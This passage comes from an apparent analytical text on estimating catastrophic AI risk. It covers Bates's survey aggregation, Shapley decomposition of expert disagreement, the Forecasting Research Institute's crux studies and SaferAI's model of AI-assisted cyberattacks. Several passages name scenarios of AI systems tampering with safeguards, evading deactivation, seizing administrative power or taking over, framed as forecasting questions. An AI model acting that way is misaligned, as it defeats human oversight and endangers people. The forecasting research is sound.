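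In a 2022 essay, Bates mixed experts' answers to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people in the field believe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about steps similar to Carlsmith's. Multiplying the typical answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI system that escapes human control. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, choosing a respondent at random for each step and using that person's answer. About half of these were below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6%.

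The simulated forecasts are so low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60%, one at 10% and a last step that is certain multiply to only 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that there are a smaller number of possible worlds where it is very high.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the overall probability of catastrophe is low. Suppose two independent steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The product can be 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%. Its median is 16%, but the overall probability is its mean, 25%, which is what the analyst would get by using 50% for both steps. More uncertainty about independent steps lowers the median of the product but doesn't change its mean. In the Analytica model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's 5% eventually lowers the median to about 0.75%,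 while the mean hardly changes.

The effect also depends on how the analyst frames the model. If humanity survives only when two things go right, each with the same uncertain probability as before, the median chance of survival is 16% and the mean is 25%. Anyone who relies on the median would now conclude that uncertainty makes catastrophe *more* likely.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, where it works for a different reason. They wanted to know the probability that our galaxy has no other civilisations. If there is a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of a billion, that probability is 50%, which the average of 500 million doesn't show. With AI, the simulated quantity is already a probability, so the analyst has to average it to find the overall chance of catastrophe.

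Mixing the respondents' answers also affected the result. In reply to a critic, Bates multiplied each person's own answers together instead.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates considered the correlations between the steps too small to undermine the argument, but keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubles the mean. Most of the difference between 17.3% and 1.6% still comes from the choice of summary. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

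Bates makes a better case for using the spread to decide what to investigate. If research could reveal whether the risk is closer to 1% or to 50%, funders could prepare for the right one instead of something in between. But the survey shows how much people's estimates differ, not how much research could reveal. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% to a question, the simulation would have treated 50% as certain, even if each of them thought that a year of research would move the answer to 1% or 99%.

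## Finding out where experts disagree and what would settle it

Pooling gives a decision-maker one number, but the experts behind it still disagree. In the four-event network, a worried expert put the probability of severe harm at 5.25% and a doubtful colleague put it at 0.43%. Their average of 2.84% doesn't show why they differ. They would learn more by naming the nodes on which they differ, giving their reasons, and agreeing in advance on what evidence would change each expert's estimates. Their disagreement would then be productive even if neither expert's overall probability changed.

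### Meaning, structure, numbers and values

People with different totals may be disagreeing about quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

| Subject of the dispute | Example from the four-event network | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Does a chatbot that flatters its users count as misaligned? | A more precise definition |
| Structure | Can a misaligned system tamper with the safeguards? | Experiments on the missing arrow, or running both diagrams |
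| Numbers | Do 40% or 4% of developers under pressure deploy a misaligned system? | Audits, tests and past cases |
| Values | Who should bear the cost of a safeguard that may turn out to be unnecessary? | Negotiation or a vote |

Starting at the top of the table saves time, because disputes over meaning or structure can look like disputes over numbers. Jackson and colleagues observe that writing on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves disputes over structure and key numbers implicit in narratives or alternative scenarios.

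Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their causal claims and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. A Bayesian network suits this kind of dispute because its arrows and tables represent causal claims and forecasts.

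This approach suits the podcast's arguments about AI companions less well, because no probability would settle the disagreement. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute figures showing that such companions reduce loneliness, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the good that people want.

Some opponents held compatible conclusions. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, the two were incompatible in 82% of pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. About three quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one unstated premise, and speakers most often left out values and definitions. The language models had to infer the missing premises from the rest of the argument, but a facilitator with both experts in the room can ask for them.

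### Swapping one table at a time

Once the experts agree on the definitions and the arrows, they can swap probability tables one at a time to find which node contributes most to their disagreement. Their probabilities of severe harm differ by a factor of 12.2. Adopting only the worried expert's table for D, the deployment of a misaligned system, raises the doubtful expert's probability of severe harm from 0.43% to 4.3%. Adopting only the worried expert's 50% for competitive pressure (R) raises it to 0.525%.

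The swaps multiply the total by 10 and by 1.22, and together these factors make up the whole 12.2. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each table's share of the gap is

share of D = log 10 / log 12.2 = 92%

share of R = log 1.22 / log 12.2 = 8%.

The experts could spend a day on competitive pressure, come to agree completely, and still be a factor of ten apart.

In percentage points, the shares depend on the order in which we swap the tables. D accounts for 3.87 points of the 4.82-point gap (80%) if we swap its table first, but 4.73 points (98%) if we swap it after R's. The logarithmic shares are the same in either order only because the doubtful expert's two entries for D are both exactly a tenth of the worried expert's. Usually the order affects logarithmic shares too.

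Suppose another sceptic gives competitive pressure a probability of 10% and misaligned deployment a probability of 10% with or without that pressure. This sceptic's total is 0.7%, and adopting both of the worried expert's tables raises it to 5.25%.

| Order of the swaps | After one swap | After both | Share of R | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, then D | 1.5% | 5.25% | 38% | 62% |
| D, then R | 1.45% | 5.25% | 64% | 36% |
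| Average of both orders | | | 51% | 49% |

Whichever table moves last gets more than 60% of the credit, because frequent pressure and a strong effect of pressure do most of their damage together. The average in the bottom row is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. With *n* disputed tables, the share of a table is

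the average, over all *n*! orders, of the change in log P(H) when that table moves,

divided by the total change in log P(H). Ten disputed tables can move in 3.6 million orders, but these involve only 1,024 different mixtures of the two experts' tables, which a computer can work through quickly for a network of moderate size.

Weighting all orders equally is a convention, so it is worth showing the experts the range as well as the average. A share can also be negative. If the doubtful expert were more pessimistic about safeguards than the other expert, that difference would hide part of the disagreement about D. Two experts with identical totals could even differ on every node.

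When experts draw different diagrams, they can exchange those first. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in another person's breakdown of the problem with one's own probabilities. If the total changes a lot, either the structure matters or the beliefs of the person filling it in are inconsistent.

### Scoring a proposed crux

The swap test shows where the gap comes from, but not who is right. For that the experts need evidence, and they can estimate beforehand how much a piece of evidence would help. Call the final outcome U and the event proposed as a crux C. A person's expected change of belief is

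P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|.

Suppose an inspector could establish for certain whether a developer has deployed a misaligned system. The worried expert thinks there is a 25% chance that one has, and would raise their risk estimate from 5.25% to 21% if the inspector confirmed it, or lower it to zero if the inspector ruled it out. The expected size of the change is 0.25 × 15.75 + 0.75 × 5.25 = 7.9 percentage points. The doubtful expert thinks there is a 2.2% chance and would move to 19.5% or to zero, so the expected size of their change is 0.8 points.

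The inspection would also end nearly all of the disagreement. If the inspector found a misaligned system, the experts' estimates would be 21% and 19.5%. Otherwise, both would be zero. The experts agree about what such a system would lead to and disagree only about how common such systems are.

Real evidence is rarely so clear. Suppose the best available evidence is a test that 60% of misaligned systems and 20% of other systems fail.

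| | Worried expert | Doubtful expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5.25% | 0.43% | 4.8 |
| System fails the test | 10.5% | 1.2% | 9.3 |
| System passes the test | 3.0% | 0.2% | 2.8 |

The worried expert gives failure a 30% probability, and the doubtful expert gives it 21%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 25%, so the expected gap after the result is 0.25 × 9.3 + 0.75 × 2.8 = 4.4 points, about 8% less than before. Even though both experts would be looking at the right node, the result would probably leave most of the gap. If the system failed, the gap would almost double, to 9.3 points.

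One reason good cruxes are hard to find is that a coherent person's present belief already equals the average of the beliefs they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people give C the same probability, they weight the answers equally, so the expected gap between them can't be smaller than the present one. Evidence narrows a gap on average only if people disagree about what the evidence will be, for example because the more worried person also thinks bad news is more likely. An analyst can therefore begin by asking both experts to forecast a long list of near-term events and looking at the ones where their forecasts differ most.

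### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes in this way in April and May 2023. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an almost total collapse lasting a million years.

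| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI has severe effects of several kinds within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The participants argued in an online forum and held calls in pairs every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. In a survey afterwards, each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

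The bottom rows of the table show how much of the dispute was about definitions. With a less extreme definition of catastrophe, the groups' estimates are somewhat closer but still differ 32-fold. The groups nearly agree when the question covers a thousand years and also counts a population crash or very low wellbeing as severe effects. Both groups also gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

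### The cruxes they found

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned 37 into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. To score them, Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the expected change, because they considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If a belief moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

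*q* log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

They averaged this over the two possible answers and divided by the score of a perfect crux, one that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. For example, someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance might give a crux a 35% chance, and expect to move to 28% if the crux happens and 15.7% if it doesn't. That crux scores only 2% of the maximum, even though it sounds relevant.

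The best question for bringing the groups together was whether the evaluation organisation METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. In the pair with the median score, a sceptic started at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9% (their aliases were Blake and Yael). A positive finding would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. Without one, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. Given their combined 22% chance of a positive finding, the gap between them should shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5%, apparently by applying the percentage from their logarithmic score to the gap in points. A positive finding would widen the gap, so the expected narrowing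 comes entirely from the drop in Yael's estimate if there is no such finding.

Another question would probably widen the gap between the groups. It was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant who put the risk at 30% would lower it to 15% if this happened and raise it to 33.8% if it did not, while a sceptic at one in a billion would not move. The concerned participant gave the event a 20% chance and the sceptic gave it 1%. If the true chance is below 20%, the concerned participant will on average end up more worried, and the gap will grow.

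Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, scored zero for the median member of both groups. The questions that mattered to one side mattered little to the other. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, and sceptics about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to a deeper disagreement about evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

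The scores are unreliable because they depend on how people think they would react to events that have not happened. One question asked about two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe, if such disasters occurred, was 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of many questions could also be due to chance.

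Some disagreements don't need to be resolved before people can act. One participant thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. In the earlier example, better monitoring is worth about $26 million to the worried expert and $2.2 million to the doubtful one, so both would buy it for $2 million.

### Better questions, and the first answers

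For *Conditional Trees*, the institute's other project of the period, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which plausible events would most change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They arranged the answers in simplified Bayesian networks and wrote 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their beliefs.

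The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The second, at 3.6%, was about AI systems taking over administrative power by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

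The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and are not trying to predict extinction. The interviews were also expensive. But the result suggests that anyone who wants to settle an argument about AI risk should not rely on whatever forecasts are already available. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the four most informative indicators and the chance of near-extinction given each one.

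At least one of the 37 questions from the adversarial collaboration now appears to have an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The sceptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Neither group expected it to change their estimates of the risk much. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not.

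AI progress has surprised forecasters before. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI later achieved. Such surprises can discredit someone's timeline without changing their view of the danger. They may still change participants' minds more than the participants predicted, since the concerned group also expected new policies to have very little effect on their views, and some members then lowered their estimates because of policy news.

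The question about alignment researchers is still open. Paul Christiano, one of the five, warned in November 2026 of a "high risk" of takeover, which gives little sign that he has halved his estimate.

### Why rational people might still disagree

Participants in the collaboration knew each other's estimates for weeks and hardly changed their own. This looks surprising given a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational Bayesians with identical priors must have identical posteriors if their posteriors and their rationality are *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

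An example shows how powerful the theorem's assumptions are. Ana and Ben both start from a 40% chance that a developer's system is misaligned. Each has seen the result of a different test, of the kind that 60% of misaligned systems and 20% of other systems fail. Ana saw a failure, which raised her estimate to 67%. Ben saw a pass, which lowered his to 25%. They tell each other only these two numbers. Ben can work out that Ana must have seen a failure, and Ana that Ben must have seen a pass. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and a pass by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so both now calculate

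odds = (0.4 / 0.6) × 3 × 0.5 = 1,

which is a probability of 50%. They agree although neither has described a test.

Now suppose that Ben had started from 4%. He and Ana can still infer each other's results, but the same two tests leave Ana at 50% and Ben at 5.9%. They have shared all their evidence and reasoned correctly, but they still disagree. Reaching agreement this way depends on the *common prior assumption*, that rational people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls this assumption problematic, and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues think that their two groups started with different priors and did not trust each other's reasoning enough to learn much from each other's numbers.

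The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that different priors are harder to defend than they look. People can ask where their priors came from. Hanson represents their beliefs about this with a *pre-prior*, and requires the two to fit together:

pre-prior probability of E, given everyone's actual priors = own prior probability of E.

A person who meets this condition must believe that their own prior would have been different only in circumstances where E really was more or less likely, and that, given their own prior, other people's priors carry no further information about E.

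Suppose a coin toss decided whether a student joined a research group whose members end up giving misaligned deployments a 40% probability or one whose members end up at 4%. The toss had nothing to do with AI, so a student who learns that it explains the whole difference can't keep treating 40% as better founded than 4% without claiming that the first group's way of forming opinions follows the truth more closely. A disagreement over that claim is an *origin dispute*. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must share the same priors.

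Real experts don't have a pre-prior to consult, and philosophers who allow rational people to hold different priors can reject Hanson's condition. It is still useful to ask both sides how they came to hold their priors. The institute found its concerned participants through a funder worried about AI risk and the funder's wider community, and most of its sceptics through forecasting tournaments. The sceptics can cite their forecasting records, though these mostly cover questions that closed within two years. Concerned experts can cite their knowledge of AI, but people who were already worried are more likely to have acquired it. Opponents can examine these claims more easily than a bare 20% or 0.12%. An analyst can ask each expert what they would believe if they had started in another field, and record the answer with the reasons for the prior.

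### Does building a network together help?

The most direct controlled evidence comes from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), an online platform from a team led by Monash University. Groups without specialist training use it to draw a network, fill in the tables and write a report. Members compare their work in Delphi-style rounds. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), Cruz and colleagues found that lay people working alone on complicated probability problems reached the correct solutions more often if they used a version of the tool than if they had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. Nyberg and colleagues, who describe the full platform in *BARD* (2022), report that it improved reasoning and written reports on suitable problems. The effect sizes suggested that drawing the network and working in a group each helped.

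This is good evidence that a network helps people reason correctly from given information, but experts on AI risk mostly disagree about the information itself, and their problems have no known correct answers to check against. These experiments also did not test whether committed opponents come to understand their dispute better.

Scholars who have done research with their opponents report mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) covers replies from 29 scholars in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had partly caused the conflicting results, which is the kind of problem a swap test is meant to find. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, so the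 sample probably makes the method look better than it is.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* credits a model with helping to settle a dispute in California. For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies could not agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. According to the article, a model used in the Rigs-to-Reefs project turned the discussion to specific assumptions, aims and options, and 20 of 22 organisations then supported the same plan, which became state law. But the article promotes this kind of modelling, and nobody can know what the parties would have agreed without the model. They also had to choose a plan for a known number of platforms, which they could do without agreeing on any probability. For AI risk, the article notes, two experts may well give probabilities of 15% and 80% for the same node.

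### When agreement is worth little

People can converge on a higher probability without learning anything new. Suppose Ana and Ben have both read the same report of a single failed test, so both are at 67%. If each mistakes the other's 67% for the result of a separate test, they both multiply the odds by 3 again and move to 86%, which is more confident than their evidence justifies. Experts should therefore find out what an opinion is based on before they count it as evidence.

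Deference makes this harder to notice. In the institute's study, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable if somebody in the group examines the evidence independently. If all its members wait for the others, the group may miss a real warning, and if they all follow the first person to change their mind, one person's mistake can spread. It helps if experts write down why they changed a number, especially whether they had seen new evidence or had only heard that a respected colleague had changed theirs.

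Experts may also choose their numbers to reach a total they already had in mind. Suppose the doubtful expert loses the argument about misaligned deployments and adopts the worried expert's table, which raises the total from 0.43% to 4.3%. The expert then lowers the probability of harm when both failures occur from 50% to 5%, which brings the total back to 0.43%. The change may be honest, because a surprising total is a good reason to recheck the inputs, but the 5% still needs its own justification. Analysts can make such adjustments easier to spot by collecting all the tables before anyone sees a total, and by asking the experts, before they debate a node, which other nodes they would revise if they lost.

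If the expert has no separate reason for the 5%, the disagreement is about the probability of severe harm, not about misaligned deployments. The expert is more confident that severe harm is unlikely than about any step leading to it, much like the sceptics who thought that the world usually changes slowly. That belief can be reasonable too, but the expert should state it as an estimate from a reference class, with a weight that others can dispute, and leave the 50% unchanged.

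## A full example: expert estimates for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The four-event network shows how the calculations work, but filling in a network for a real risk is harder. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an attempt to do this for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and a companion paper by Barrett and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it. Jackson and colleagues count both papers among the few publications that have become a foundation for modelling AI risks. The team wanted to know how much more damage attackers would do each year with full access to AI of a given ability. They call the increase in a risk factor from this access *uplift*.

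### Nine scenarios and four risk factors

The team's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. They discarded unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence companies, and those in which AI would hardly help. They favoured attacks that are already common and settled on nine scenarios after consulting four cybersecurity experts. The attacker categories come from a five-level scale by RAND.

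| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1. An amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirecting a company's invoice payments |
| 2. One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; stealing logins to sell |
| 3. About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading an online service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| 4. A leading cyber-capable institution | Disrupting a small power network; disrupting a large one |
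| 5. A top unit of a leading state | Stealing military designs |

This selection omits new kinds of attack that only AI would make possible. Murray and colleagues think these probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months, the period their method covers.

In each scenario, the expected damage is a product of four risk factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

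With made-up numbers, 200 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success would cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ = 2.07. Separating the factors also shows whether AI brings in new criminals or makes existing ones more productive.

### A baseline without AI

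The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single trial, and the reviewer might have missed smaller errors.

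The baseline may also include some help from AI. It is supposed to describe attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark tasks, but much of the data comes from the two or three years before the study. By May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks. If some attackers in the data benefited from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

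### Benchmark scores as root nodes

The root nodes of each network represent an AI system's results on two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The team considered more than twenty benchmarks but rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or needed another AI model to mark the answers.

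The tasks in each benchmark are ranked by difficulty. Each state of a root node stands for the hardest task the AI can solve, assuming it can also solve all the easier ones. Arrows lead from the root nodes to the risk factors. For each factor, experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had full access to an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Anyone can then estimate the risk from a new AI model by entering its benchmark scores.

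AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent at the time had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Barrett and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task upward, stopping before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would bring the total to 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

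The human experts considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so the team also had to round the results. On Cybench, the best model's level corresponded to about the 20th task, and the team rounded it down to the 11th. On BountyBench, they used a task that they rank 13th in one part of the paper and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, their rule required rounding down to the 3rd task. The estimate for current AI therefore depends on these conversions as well as on the experts' answers.

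### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The team chose each scenario's steps from the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue mentioned earlier. An attack succeeds only if all its steps do, so the probability of success is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B),

where *s* stands for success at a step and *B* for the benchmark level.

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on all the earlier propositions, but here each step is conditional only on the one before it. This makes no difference if attackers can reach a step only by completing all the previous ones. It does matter if experts take the question literally and consider only the last step. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each step succeeds 80% of the time, and the other half have strong defences, so that each step succeeds 20% of the time. An eight-step attack on a random company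 then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.8⁸ + 0.5 × 0.2⁸ = 8.4%.

An expert who knows only that the previous step succeeded should give the next one a 68% chance of success. Multiplying these answers gives 0.5 × 0.68⁷ = 3.4%, less than half the correct figure. An attacker who has completed seven steps is almost certainly facing weak defences, but a single success is much weaker evidence of that. Conditioning on the benchmark level accounts for the AI's ability as a common cause, but not for the target's defences.

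The tables also omit the probability that a step succeeds when the previous one has failed. The team didn't need it to calculate the probability of a successful attack, because in their model the attack fails if any step fails. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the network can't answer arbitrary questions about the steps.

For example, suppose 50% of attackers complete one step, and 40% of those go on to complete the next. Investigators find evidence that an attacker completed the later step and want to know whether the attacker also completed the earlier one. If the later step requires the earlier one, the attacker certainly did. If 10% of the attackers who fail at the earlier step still complete the later one, the probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. The experts never estimated how often attackers complete the later step after failing at the earlier one, so the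 network can't compute this probability.

### Turning answers into distributions

The experts answered IDEA's four questions for each estimate. For probabilities, software fits a beta distribution to these answers. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20% and they are 90% confident that the true value lies between 8% and 47%. Beta(3, 9) fits these answers closely. It peaks at 20%, but its mean is 3/12 = 25%, because the interval extends further above the peak than below it.

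Barrett and colleagues treat the best guess as the peak of the distribution, citing evidence that people tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. The difference between the peak and the mean matters more as the number of steps grows. For three steps like this one, multiplying the best guesses gives a combined probability of 0.8%, while multiplying the means, which is correct when the errors are independent, gives 1.6%.

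Numbers of attackers and amounts of money can be greater than one, so the team fits a *PERT distribution* to them. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*. If its peak is at *m*, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

With a lowest value of 1, a peak at 3 and a highest value of 20, the mean is (1 + 12 + 20) / 6 = 5.5. The software sets *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the expert's interval as closely as possible.

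No value can lie above *b*, which is a drawback when estimating damage. If the numbers in this example are millions of dollars, the average attack costs $5.5 million. If one attack in a hundred cost $1 billion instead, the average would be about $15 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when giving an ordinary interval.

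To combine the factors, a simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time avoids combinations of answers that no expert gave, which mixing the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers produced. But the simulation still draws each factor independently, so its range of damage is probably too narrow, like the bow-tie model's.

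### Nine experts on one scenario

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each had to give about 50 estimates with intervals and reasons. After a workshop led by superforecasters, they revised their answers in a second round. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of the project, puts the cost of this scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. Language models in the role of experts estimated the uplift for the other eight scenarios.

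In the workshop, some experts argued that AI would add few new attackers because the main obstacle is getting into an established criminal group, not technical skill. Victims take a group more seriously if it has a reputation, but joining one may require a large deposit. Others thought newcomers could manage alone. The experts also considered whether groups would use AI to attack more often. AI could save them a lot of technical work, but more attacks might attract unwanted attention.

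One of the largest disagreements was about whether victims would pay. Many experts found it hard to infer from a hacking test how well an AI would negotiate a ransom. Some argued that an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others, while others argued that recent training methods have weakened this link. This is partly a dispute about the diagram, because a benchmark that is weak evidence of negotiating skill should not be the only parent of the node for whether victims pay.

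Two unusual answers deserve more attention than the paper gives them. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently ignoring the baseline, but may instead have thought the baseline was wrong. In that case, comparing the two numbers would make a disagreement about ordinary crime look like a benefit of AI. Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability, which would be sensible if they considered the benchmark irrelevant to that factor. A facilitator can find out by asking both experts for their reasons.

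Barrett and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's intervals and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the intervals always widened with distance, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but only if the experts have much the same information. Someone who has negotiated with ransomware groups may have good reason to disagree confidently with the other eight. The measure also can't detect errors that the whole group shares.

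The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities have an upper limit. A step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, but an estimate of damage can rise tenfold. Murray and colleagues therefore expect extra effort to be most useful initially on the quantities.

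### What the models calculated

With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who redirect invoice payments. Expected damage rose further when the imagined AI could solve nearly all the tasks in both benchmarks. Barrett and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the changes among the four factors. No factor contributed the most in every case, and attempts per attacker never contributed the most. There was no clear sign in the two ransomware scenarios that AI would lead criminals to shift to larger companies.

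Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage. One explanation, which came from the language models, is that current AI tools might mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. Barrett and colleagues give another, an artefact of the method. Some baseline distributions had a long upper tail, and the language models often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

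The earlier PERT example, with a peak at 3 and a mean of 5.5, shows the effect. Suppose the estimate with AI runs from 2 to 6, with a peak at 4. The most likely value has risen by a third, but the mean has fallen to 4, so the model calculates that AI reduces the factor by 27%. An analyst who compared the peaks as well as the means would notice the discrepancy.

The models can also show which steps stop attackers most often. The team measures a step's share of the difficulty as

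log P(step) / log P(success).

If three steps succeed with probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, their shares are 68%, 22% and 10%. The human experts estimated that attackers without AI have more trouble gaining extra permissions than spreading to other machines, but that with the AI of late 2025 they have more trouble spreading. Defenders could use such estimates to plan ahead, although these depend on the judgements of nine people.

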